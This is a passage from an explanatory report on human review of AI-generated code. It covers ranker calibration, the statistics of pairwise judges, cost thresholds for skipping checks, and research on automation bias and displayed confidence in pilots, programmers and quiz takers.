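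Average calibration can also miss faults at the very top of the scale. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result of best-of-N selection depends on how often candidates succeed at each rank, and that the highest ranks matter more as N grows. By its formula, half of all top picks come from the highest-scoring 16 per cent of possible candidates when N = 4, and from the top 1 per cent when N = 64. If the highest scores tend to go to faulty answers, adding candidates can make the top pick worse. Such failures were rare in the paper's tests on public data from several fields, but all of them occurred in code generation. A success rate for top picks measured with four candidates may therefore not hold with eight.

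*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, distinguishes finding the best option from estimating how good it is. A ranker can pick the best candidate and still score it too high. For each past top pick, the team should record the score, the number of candidates and whether the code passed tests that the ranker had not used.

### The threshold for lighter checking

Whether 78 per cent is high enough for a confidence flag depends on what the reviewer will do differently. If the flag is meant to let them skip a check, the designer can compare the cost of the check with the loss it prevents. Let

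- p be the chance that the top pick is correct,
- c be the time the check takes,
- d be the chance that the check finds a fault if there is one, and
- L be the extra time lost when a fault is found after merging, once the code has become part of the project, instead of before.

Without the check, the expected extra loss is (1 − p) × d × L. Skipping the check pays only if this is less than c, which means that

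p > 1 − c / (d × L)

Suppose a check takes 15 minutes and finds 80 per cent of faults, and a bad merge wastes 300 minutes. Skipping the check then saves time on average only if p, the probability that the candidate is correct, exceeds 1 − 15/(0.8 × 300), or about 94 per cent. At 78 per cent, skipping it saves 15 minutes but loses an expected 53, so the flag in the invented record should not lead anyone to check less.

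The threshold moves a good deal with the assumptions:

| Check takes | Check finds | Bad merge costs | Chance of correctness must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% of faults | 60 minutes | 69% |
| 15 minutes | 80% of faults | 300 minutes | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 80% of faults | 3,000 minutes | 99.4% |
| 15 minutes | 30% of faults | 300 minutes | 83% |

The last row has a lower threshold because the check is poor, so skipping it loses less. Improving the check would make more sense than showing "confident" more often. For a reviewer who shortens a check instead of skipping it, c is the time saved and d is the chance of missing a fault that the full check would have found.

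The formula doesn't account for how people respond to a displayed figure. It also treats all flagged picks alike. A change to a payment system needs a higher threshold than a change to the wording of a help page, so a single flag for both must use the higher threshold.

A team could try to reach 94 per cent by raising the cut-off. Suppose that 120 of the 400 picks scored at least 0.97 and 114 of these were correct, which is 95 per cent. With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 90 to 98 per cent, so the true rate could still be below 94 per cent. Even if every pick were correct, the team would need at least 49 picks before a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level ruled out a true rate of 94 per cent or less.

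Choosing the cut-off that did best in the record also means selecting among noisy results, which can make its success rate look too high. In Hu and Tang's self-improvement loops, which repeatedly reused the same tasks to choose between versions, final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 tasks and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The team should therefore choose the cut-off on one part of the record and measure the flag's success rate on the rest.

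A "confident" flag must also be right more often than the ranker's top picks are overall. The top pick of Kwok and colleagues' ranker was correct on 78 per cent of problems, so a reviewer of those picks would learn nothing from a flag that was right 78 per cent of the time.

### Testing whether two candidates are too close to call

A designer also can't take a cut-off for the margin from another system, because what a margin means varies with the model and task. Rathnasuriya and Yang tested 13 signals, including the margin between a model's two highest class probabilities. Read directly as confidence, this margin differed from the actual success rate by 35 to 51 percentage points in its worst bin, depending on the model and task. None of the 13 signals was reliable for every model and both tasks.

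With a pairwise judge, the designer can repeat the comparison instead. The ranker compares the top pick with the next candidate ten times, five times in each order. If the judge has no real preference, each verdict is like the toss of a coin, and the binomial distribution gives the chance of a split at least as uneven as the one observed:

| Result of ten comparisons | Chance of a split at least this uneven (two-sided p) |
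|---|---|
| 6 to 4 | 0.75 |
| 7 to 3 | 0.34 |
| 8 to 2 | 0.11 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.02 |
| 10 to 0 | 0.002 |

If a candidate wins seven of ten comparisons, the result is compatible with chance, so the screen should show a close-call notice. Nine wins out of ten would be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. If each candidate wins all five comparisons in which it appears first, the total is 5 to 5, and the judge is reacting to the order rather than the code.

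A 7 to 3 result doesn't show that the candidates are equally good. A judge that favours B in 70 per cent of comparisons would give B nine or more wins out of ten only about 15 per cent of the time. With 50 comparisons, a 70 per cent result (35 wins) would have a p-value below 0.01. But with enough comparisons, even a 52 per cent preference would pass the test, and few reviewers would want it flagged. The designer has to decide how many comparisons to run and how strong a preference should count as a clear lead.

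The comparisons should also be new. If the ranker ranked A first because A had won most of its earlier comparisons, some of those wins may have been luck, and counting them again would exaggerate A's lead.

Repeated verdicts can show that a judge is consistent, but not that it is right. A judge that overlooks the remainder in the bill-splitting example may prefer A for its brevity ten times out of ten, which gives a p-value of 0.002 even though A loses cents. Repetition averages out random variation between verdicts, but it can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Running A and B on 100 cents split among three people would reveal the error without any judge.

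The Bradley–Terry model turns the results of many comparisons into a single scale. It gives each candidate a strength θ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

A fitting program finds the strengths that best explain the observed wins. If one candidate beats another 7 to 3, the difference in strength is ln(7/3), or 0.85, with a standard error of about 0.69, so the approximate 95 per cent interval includes zero. This agrees with the coin-toss calculation. A 9 to 1 result gives a difference of 2.20 with a standard error of 1.05, and the interval just excludes zero. After a 10 to 0 result the estimate has no upper limit, so practical versions of the program pull extreme values towards zero.

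Kwok and colleagues' preference formula has the same form, but it uses the judge's scores directly instead of strengths fitted to wins. The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that the candidates fit on one scale. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, no set of strengths can describe the results, and the screen shouldn't present a ranking as clear.

The formula uses only the differences between strengths. Adding 5 to every strength leaves all the predicted wins unchanged, so three excellent candidates and three useless ones can have the same strengths.

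### Combining correctness and margin

The designer therefore needs to estimate each top pick's chance of being correct from the record of past top picks, and measure its lead over the next candidate through repeated comparisons. Together, these two measurements give the four cases in the table. A high chance is one above the threshold for lighter checking, and a large margin is a lead that holds up when the comparison is repeated.

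| Chance that the top pick is correct | Margin | Example | What the reviewer needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | large | B ahead of A | The top pick probably works and is better than the next one. A lighter check may be enough. |
| high | small | B and C | The top pick probably works, but the ranker can't separate it from the next one. The reviewer should see where they differ. |
| low | large | A ahead of the version that always divides by three | The top pick is the better of the two but may well be wrong. It needs a full check. |
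| low | small | A and its renamed copy | The ranker has no clear favourite, and both may be wrong. Choosing between them is less urgent than testing them or rewriting the request. |

The screen should show a confidence flag only in the first two cases, even if the margin in the third is wide. In the last two cases, it should also show that the best available version may not be good enough.

If the team has too few past outcomes to estimate the chance that a candidate is correct, it should treat that chance as low. It should do the same when past outcomes may no longer apply because the ranker or coding model is new.

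### Ties from noise and ties from a silent request

Two candidates can be close because the ranker is unreliable or because the request doesn't say which behaviour the programmer wants. Suppose a request to split a bill requires the shares to add up to the total, and only one candidate meets that requirement. If a judge sometimes prefers one candidate and sometimes the other, the tie comes from noise, and a better judge or one more test would show which candidate is right.

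B and C are close because the request doesn't specify what should happen when there are zero people. More comparisons can't supply that requirement, and unless the judge can infer it from the calling code, only the programmer can.

The same ambiguity affects a model's own confidence. Gros and Devanbu note that uncertainty about generated code may come from an ambiguous request rather than the model's limited ability. Lin and colleagues suggest that this is why low token probabilities were a weaker sign of error in revisions that answer review comments. Such comments often allow several correct edits, so a model may spread its probability over them even if all would work. A low score can therefore mean that the code is doubtful or that the programmer has a choice to make.

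A request that leaves a case unspecified doesn't always produce a tie. A judge may prefer C nine times out of ten because the special rule for zero people looks careful. The margin would then be large, and the screen would show "confident" even though the programmer never decided how to handle that case. Repeated comparisons can't detect this problem, so the tool should also compare what the two candidates do.

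The tool can run both candidates on many inputs and collect those on which the results differ. If it finds none, the candidates may differ only in style or speed, although an untested input could still separate them. If it finds some, the next step is to check each one against the request. When 100 cents are split among three people, the request determines the answer, and A is wrong. The request does not determine the answer when there are zero people, so the reviewer needs to see that input with both results, an error from B and an empty list from C.

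## Automation bias, from cockpits to code review

A review screen can display the input on which two candidates differ, but the reviewer still has to read and act on it. Psychologists who studied pilots and other users of automated systems distinguish two ways people fail to do so. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system did not report it, and a commission error when they follow the system's wrong advice despite available evidence against it.

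A wrong top pick can lead to either an omission error or a commission error. Suppose the ranker puts Candidate A first in the bill-splitting example, with a favorable comment on its short code and no mention of leftover cents. A reviewer who relies on the comment and never tries an uneven bill makes an omission error. If the screen also shows that A's shares of 100 cents add up to 99, and the reviewer still accepts A because the ranker picked it, the reviewer makes a commission error. Adding a test result to the screen could prevent the omission error but not the commission error.

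Researchers do not all use the same terms for over-reliance. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues connect automation bias with incorrect advice and complacency with missing advice. They studied both at the system's first failure after a run of correct advice. A reviewer whose ranker has been right for weeks is in the same position.

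### The flight experiments

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people's errors on a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. Eighty student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half with the computer's help and half with the instruments alone (Aviation Today, *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer*, 2000). The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Volunteers who had its help could have caught its mistakes by reading the instruments, which were always right.

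When the aid failed to report an event, volunteers using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those flying on instruments alone. Volunteers with the aid also followed wrong recommendations that the instruments contradicted.

*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compares the same events with and without an aid, and attributes omission errors to the aid itself, not to general complacency. It limits this conclusion to omissions. Commission errors are harder to compare because people without an aid have no wrong advice to follow. The aid also modestly improved performance on the events it handled correctly, so people can do better with an aid most of the time and much worse when it fails.

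Professional pilots also made both omission and commission errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with computerised displays on simulated routes that gave them chances to make each. Making some of the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. But the researchers analysed this after the experiment, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Telling code reviewers they will answer for bad merges may therefore not reduce their errors.

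### Attention, workload and the limits of training

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments up to that time and explained both errors largely by attention. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and their manual work competed with the automated task for attention. For example, a person steering by hand looks less often at a gauge that a computer is already monitoring.

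A person may also look at an instrument that contradicts the recommendation, fail to take in what it shows, and follow the recommendation anyway. Opening a diff or scrolling past a failed test is therefore weak evidence that a code reviewer has checked it.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not remove complacency. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevented it. An on-screen reminder to check carefully is therefore unlikely to be enough, and a designer may have to change how the review is arranged.

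Parasuraman and Riley earlier listed other influences on monitoring, including the automation's reliability and consistency. They called over-reliance "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse", which is roughly under-reliance.

### When checking less is reasonable

In 2000, Moray and Inagaki objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Someone watching several instruments can't look at all of them continuously, and the best schedule gives little time to one that rarely fails. Someone who follows it will still miss some failures. To call anyone complacent, a researcher has to work out how often an ideal observer would look and show that the person looked less.

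*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied this idea to a flight simulation with one automated task. The model assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention and treated the one with the lowest penalty as the most efficient. When the researchers applied it to data from an earlier experiment, people whose automation's reliability was constant and high had monitored it less efficiently than they could have. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which the researchers considered inconsistent with complacency causing the missed failures.

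The threshold for lighter checking gives a similar benchmark for code review. With the earlier figures, a check takes 15 minutes and finds 80 per cent of faults, and a bad merge wastes 300 minutes. Checking 100 top picks therefore takes 1,500 minutes.

| Correct top picks | Wrong top picks | Time that checking would save | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 of 100 | 3 | 0.8 × 3 × 300 = 720 minutes | skip the check |
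| 78 of 100 | 22 | 0.8 × 22 × 300 = 5,280 minutes | check |

A reviewer who never checks accepts every wrong top pick, so the wrong-pick acceptance rate is 100 per cent in both rows. But not checking saves the team 780 minutes in the first row and loses it 3,780 in the second, so the acceptance rate alone cannot distinguish a sensible decision to save time from automation bias.

A researcher could distinguish automation bias from sensible effort-saving by varying how reliable the ranker is, how long a check takes and how much harm a fault would do, and telling the reviewers. People who are saving effort sensibly should check more when the ranker is unreliable or the change affects payments. If they check equally little in every condition, sensible effort-saving doesn't explain their behaviour. The reviewer's own incentives also matter, because skipping a check saves the reviewer time but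 may leave a colleague to repair the program.

Errors that save no effort are better evidence of bias. A reviewer who has already read a failed test beside the top pick saves no checking time by accepting that pick. Mosier and colleagues also found evidence of this kind in pilots. When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" confirming signals that had not been present. Saving effort might explain why a pilot didn't look at an instrument, but it doesn't explain these false memories.

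### Reviewers who start from an automated review

The closest programming equivalent to the flight experiments is a controlled experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024). The researchers planted 48 issues, ranging from duplicated code to faulty logic, in small Java and Python programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. A third of the reviews started without an existing review, and a third started from one written by ChatGPT using GPT-4. The rest started from a review listing all the planted issues, which the researchers had written but presented as automated.

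On average, the developers kept 89 per cent of the issues that ChatGPT had raised. ChatGPT's reviews already contained an average of 42 per cent of the planted issues, and the final reviews contained a median of 50 per cent, the same as the reviews written without help. The developers therefore found hardly any of the planted issues that ChatGPT had missed, such as a function that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16.

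Developers who had ChatGPT's help still found some issues themselves. Their final reviews listed 11.8 issues on average, 7.1 from ChatGPT and nearly five of their own. But developers without help listed 7.7, and two outside programmers rated ChatGPT's additional issues as less serious than the planted ones.

Starting from ChatGPT's review also led reviewers to comment on more of the same lines. Together, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for the unaided group, although individual reviews in the two groups covered similar numbers of lines. A team that gives two people the same automated review may therefore gain less from the second person than it expects.

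The automated reviews didn't save a measurable amount of time either. Even the complete list didn't, because the developers still had to understand each comment and compare it with the code.

With only 24 reviews in each condition, these results are imprecise. Based on the reported standard error, ChatGPT's review could have halved or doubled the odds of finding a planted issue. The experiment also used no deliberately false comments, so it provides better evidence on errors of omission than on errors of commission. It did not involve a ranker, but a comment explaining a top pick could narrow a reviewer's search in the same way.

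### Programmers who work with an assistant

People may be less critical while writing code with an assistant than while reviewing a finished change. Saarland University's *Software developers show less constructive scepticism when using AI assistants* (2025) describes a study of 19 students who developed algorithms and added them to a shared project. Twelve worked in six human pairs, and seven alone with GitHub Copilot. The students with Copilot were more likely to accept suggestions without examining them, while the human pairs asked more critical questions and looked more closely at each other's work.

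The researchers observed this behaviour directly, but in only 13 sessions. A human partner also expects an answer and can defend a suggestion, so some of the difference may come from ordinary conversation. The comparison does not show that the students would have examined a stranger's code more closely than Copilot's.

Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, watched seven students and seven professionals work for an hour each on their own projects while thinking aloud. They divided the sessions into 2,013 actions and classified each one by the cognitive biases it appeared to show. At least one bias applied to 456 of the 808 actions that involved a language model, or 56 per cent, compared with 44 per cent of the other actions. (The abstract misdescribes the 56 per cent as the language model's share of all biased actions, which was 46 per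 cent.)

The category that includes automation bias covered 102 of the 808 actions. One participant who did not want to deal with HTML asked ChatGPT for a complete dashboard and copied the code without reading it. When it failed, he switched to another assistant and kept pasting in its versions until one ran without an error, seven minutes later. Another participant made the opposite mistake. After one faulty answer from ChatGPT, he dismissed a later, correct answer because he thought it repeated the first.

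It is less clear that the biases did harm. Participants later undid or discarded 29.8 per cent of the biased actions involving a language model, compared with 29.5 per cent of all actions involving one. An hour is also too short for many faults to show up. The researchers had to infer each bias from what a participant did and said, but copying and running code can be a reasonable way to test a dashboard that nobody depends on yet.

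### Code labelled as AI-written

The eye-tracking study, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss of scrutiny. In it, 32 practitioners from 20 organisations reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code before ChatGPT existed. The researchers added faults to it, labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool, and showed the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw the same passage without it, so differences in the code could not explain the result.

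Participants looked longer at labelled code. The label added about five seconds to a six-line passage that usually took 15 seconds, and about 15 seconds, or 60 per cent, to a more complex 25-line passage. The researchers also measured how far the eyes jumped between resting points, because short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming. The label made no credible difference to the length of the jumps.

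In interviews, 20 of the 32 participants said they judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria. Many said they reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but their eye movements showed only that they spent longer on it. One test manager said he paid little attention to AI-written code unless he had extra time, yet he looked longer at the labelled passages. Khojah and colleagues did not score how many faults the participants found, so the extra time may not have improved the reviews.

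In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about pull requests, which are changes that developers submit for review before they are added to a project. About 65 per cent said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones, and 61 per cent said they required more evidence before approving them. If some doubt remained, 44 per cent said they would block an AI-written change, and 19 per cent a human-written one.

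*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) surveyed researchers who program and analysed 527 written accounts of how they had checked AI-generated code for a particular task. Just over half described running the code, 3 per cent mentioned automated tests and 2 per cent mentioned review by another person. Respondents' confidence in their evaluation was not reliably related to the checks they reported. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in themselves.

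These answers need not conflict with Rahman and colleagues' survey. O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents about one task they remembered, often in code they wrote for their own research, while Rahman and colleagues asked professionals how they judge changes submitted to a shared project. People may also report stricter standards than they apply, as some of Khojah and colleagues' participants did.

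The behavioural studies also differ in their tasks. The Saarland students wanted working code and had a tool that offered it. The eye-tracking participants only reviewed code, in a laboratory, and saw a label showing who had supposedly written it but no recommendation to accept it. A top pick on a review screen combines the two situations because it carries both an AI label and a recommendation. Reviewers who see that recommendation might not pay the extra attention that Khojah and colleagues measured.

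According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, Singh and colleagues showed 385 developers code revisions labelled as human-written or AI-written and asked whether to accept them. The label had no statistically supported effect, but the developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

### Review load

Outside the laboratory, reviewers also have to keep up with a queue of work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. The number of pull requests eventually grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to review.

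| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three changes a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers as a whole commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes without a comment grew much faster. Given the shares and the growth in volume, for every 100 changes at the start, 39 received a written human comment and 61 did not. By the end, those figures had risen to about 65 and 245.

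The AI label does not seem to explain the decline. When He and colleagues adjusted for size and compared changes by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to receive a human review. The labelled changes received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer from first review to merge. This fits the eye-tracking result, because reviewers can spend longer on each AI-written change they review and still review a smaller share of all changes.

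Studies of public projects also seem to disagree, but they counted different changes. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by people with AI were closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of human review than human-written code. Changes that nobody reviewed have no review conversation, so they could not lower that average. He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds at their company.

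Best-of-N adds to the reviewer's load, since reading four candidates can mean reading four times as much code. The extra work makes it more tempting to accept the marked candidate, whether or not the ranker has proved reliable.

He and colleagues did not find that the lighter review lowered quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures don't capture faults that nobody has noticed yet, so the company may have saved effort sensibly or may have undiscovered problems. An approval without comment is also ambiguous, since the reviewer may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong.

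## How a displayed confidence level changes what reviewers accept

A busy reviewer already has a reason to accept the marked candidate, and a confidence flag adds another. Researchers have studied the effect of displayed confidence mostly with puzzles, quizzes and predictions. The one experiment found with programmers tested a tool that highlighted doubtful parts of a program instead of rating the whole program.

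### High, medium and low labels

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's answer with a note that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident. They could then change their own answer. The AI was a script that answered ten puzzles correctly and ten incorrectly.

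The confidence label matched the outcome on eight puzzles, showing high confidence for a right answer or low confidence for a wrong one. It was misleading on seven, where this was reversed, and showed medium confidence on five. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between their first and final answers when the label matched the outcome, and by 2 points when it was misleading.

Every participant saw a label on every puzzle, so the experiment can't show whether an accurate label is better than none. Everyone also solved the same puzzles in the same order, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. The matching labels were always right, which no real tool could achieve. A calibrated flag of "90%" would match the outcome on nine picks out of ten and mislead the reviewer on the other.

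The researchers also measured how often people made each kind of error. Each figure below is the odds of the harmful response divided by the odds of the helpful one, so a figure above 1 means the harmful response was more common.

| Label | Giving up a right answer when the advice was wrong | Staying with a wrong answer when the advice was right |
|---|---|---|
| high | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| medium | 0.07 | 1.44 |
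| low | 0.14 | 5.96 |

People followed wrong advice about three times as often when it had a high confidence label as when it had a low one. Even with the high label, most people who had started with the right answer kept it. The low label had a larger effect in the other direction, leading people to reject right advice far more often than they took it. On a review screen, a low label could lead reviewers to pass over a top-ranked candidate that works. Reviewers could run the candidate's tests, though, whereas the puzzle solvers had little else to judge the advice by. In a pilot, people working alone had solved only about 26 per cent of the puzzles.

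Participants also rated how useful the advice was on a four-point scale. High-confidence advice averaged 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87. Advice with matching labels scored only slightly higher than advice with misleading labels (2.21 versus 2.09). A team that relied on such ratings could raise them just by showing "high confidence" more often.

Few people notice when a confidence score is misleading. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), separate groups worked with an overconfident, an underconfident or a well-calibrated AI. Only 26 per cent of the first group recognised the overconfidence, and 29 per cent of the second recognised the underconfidence. The rate of misuse, or over-reliance, was 41 per cent with the overconfident AI and 28 per cent with the well-calibrated one.

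### Scores that change reliance but not accuracy

Even an accurate confidence score may not improve decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict from eight facts, such as age and occupation, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction, then decided whether to use the model's instead. Half saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people, and the researchers had checked that these figures were accurate.

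When the model's confidence was above 80 per cent, people who saw the score used its prediction more often than people who did not. Between 50 and 80 per cent, the score made little difference. The pattern was the same when participants had to hand over the decision without seeing the model's prediction, which resembles merging a change without reading it. People who saw no score relied on the model about equally at every confidence level.

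Showing the confidence score led participants to rely on the model more appropriately, but it did not significantly improve final accuracy. Participants alone were right 65 per cent of the time and the model 75 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because people and the model found the same cases hard. When the model was confident, participants mostly agreed with it already, so switching to its prediction changed few answers. When it was unsure, their own predictions were no better than the model's.

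The same could happen with code. A low score on B or C helps a reviewer who knows how the calling code treats an empty table, because the ranker lacks that information. But a low score on A helps a reviewer who overlooks the remainder, as the judge did, only if it prompts them to run another test.

Experience can also outweigh the displayed number. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) summarises a 2022 study by Rechkemmer and Yin, which found that stated confidence affected whether people believed an AI's answer was right, but the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted it. Reviewers may likewise trust their memory of earlier picks more than the score on the current one.

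More recent experiments have not found that showing probabilities makes people much more accurate either. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of 20 on visual puzzles and on logic questions from a law-school admission test. Some groups saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw its probability for every option. The AI was right on 60% of the questions.

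| Task and display | Took right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, with probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic questions, answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic questions, with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the logic questions, people who saw probabilities corrected more of the AI's wrong answers but also accepted fewer of its right ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the visual puzzles, showing probabilities did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the answer alone.

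Cohen and colleagues then applied a rule to the visual-puzzle responses. It used the AI's answer whenever the margin between the AI's two highest probabilities passed a threshold, and the participant's answer otherwise. The rule would have raised accuracy from 60.5 to 69.5 per cent, which suggests that the margin held information participants had not used. But the researchers devised the rule after the experiment, and the gain came from accepting 95 per cent of the right advice. The rule corrected only 31 per cent of the wrong advice, less than the participants had, so it would not suit a team mainly worried about bad merges.

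### Learning to correct a misleading score

Someone who reviews with the same tool every day might learn that it is right only 70% of the time when it shows 90% confidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can make this correction. In the study, 200 participants watched moving dots, saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most, and judged whether the AI was right. Each colour always had the same number of dots, so the AI's confidence score was the only useful clue. The AI was recorded as right half the time, and participants learned the outcome after each of 50 judgements.

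| Confidence scores | Accuracy in the first ten judgements | Accuracy in the last ten |
|---|---|---|
| standard | 62% | 86% |
| too high | 55% | 87% |
| too low | 62% | 88% |
| reversed, so that a higher score meant a lower chance of being right | 42% | 69% |

When the AI's confidence scores were too high, participants accepted 62 per cent of its wrong answers at first, but only 19 per cent by the end. Reversed scores were much harder to learn. In that group, 44 per cent failed to get above 60 per cent accuracy over the last 20 judgements, compared with under 15 per cent in each of the other groups.

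Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a formula that resembles Platt scaling, carried out in the head. If the screen shows confidence c, the person believes that the AI is right with probability v, where

ln(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is how strongly they respond to its score. When the person learns the outcome g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, both numbers shift in proportion to the error:

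new b = b + α × (g − v)

new w = w + α × (g − v) × ln(c / (1 − c))

The learning rate α sets the step size. In the fitted model, it differs between b and w, and between right and wrong answers.

On average, participants started with b at about 0.60 and w at about 0.69. Someone with these values reads "90%" as 89 per cent and "50%" as 65 per cent. If α is fixed at 0.18 for illustration, learning that an answer marked "90%" was wrong lowers b to 0.44 and w to 0.34, and the person reads the next "90%" as 76 per cent. If they never learn the outcome, they keep reading "90%" as 89 per cent.

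These conditions were unusually good for learning. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have judged 97 per cent of the answers correctly. Feedback was immediate, and the experiment took about nine minutes. Code rankers give weaker signals, and reviewers wait much longer to learn the outcome.

### When people never learn the right answer

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied whether people received feedback. Participants in the four experiments saw no confidence scores, but the experiments tested whether people learn from an adviser's record, which a reviewer would have to do to discount a misleading confidence flag.

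In the first two experiments, students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for. Over the first four discussions, it was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it argued against the student's answer to a question they had been unsure about. Students in the first experiment saw the correct answer after every discussion, while students in the second never saw it. The table gives the share of students who adopted the AI's answer in the fifth discussion.

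| Adviser's record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| always right | 95% | 90% |
| half right | 80% | 88% |
| always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. Trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes, whereas the researchers had expected people to begin cautiously and gain trust.

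The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or no feedback. For the last question, the researchers used the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Some students had a conversation with the adviser, while others saw only one line presenting the wrong answer as correct. The table shows how many students gave up their own correct answer.

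| Form of advice | Feedback, adviser previously right | Feedback, adviser previously wrong | No feedback, adviser previously right | No feedback, adviser previously wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conversation | 67% | 21% | 38% | 48% |
| one line | 25% | 6% | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, the differences between previously right and previously wrong advisers were not significant. The one-line advice, which is the closest to a thumbs-up beside a candidate, persuaded far fewer people than a conversation did. A reviewer who asks the coding agent to defend its top pick may therefore be easier to mislead than one who only sees the thumbs-up.

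Feedback did not protect people whose adviser had a good record. After four correct discussions, the adviser talked two-thirds of them out of a right answer that they had given with about 95 per cent confidence on average. In the fourth experiment, which also included feedback, people trusted AI advisers more than human ones (83 per cent compared with 65 per cent), and a good record helped the AI advisers more than the human ones.

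People's opinions of an adviser may not show how much they rely on it. Students in the second experiment thought the adviser that was always wrong made mistakes somewhat more often than the one that was always right (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both about equally. A survey could therefore find that reviewers have some doubt about a flag they still follow.

Jones and colleagues point out that outside the laboratory, feedback may be late, hard to connect with the advice, or absent. Code review can have all three problems. If a reviewer merges Candidate A, the first uneven bill may arrive weeks later. Another programmer may repair the function without knowing that a ranker recommended it. When a reviewer rejects a flagged pick that works, usually nobody checks.

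### Highlighting doubtful code

The direct evidence from programmers comes from Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*. They asked 30 employees of a large technology company to repair three short, faulty Python programs written by Codex, then a code-completion model. Each participant repaired one program without highlights, one with highlights on the least probable tokens, and one with highlights on the tokens that programmers were most likely to edit.

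The researchers had first asked other programmers to repair the same programs to find the likely edits. They highlighted a token if at least four of six people had changed it. For the other version, they highlighted tokens that Codex had given a probability below about 0.69, so that both versions marked a similar amount of text.

| Highlighting | Average time | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 9.28 minutes | 38.3% |
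| least probable tokens | 9.58 minutes | 30.0% |
| likely edits | 8.61 minutes | 50.0% |

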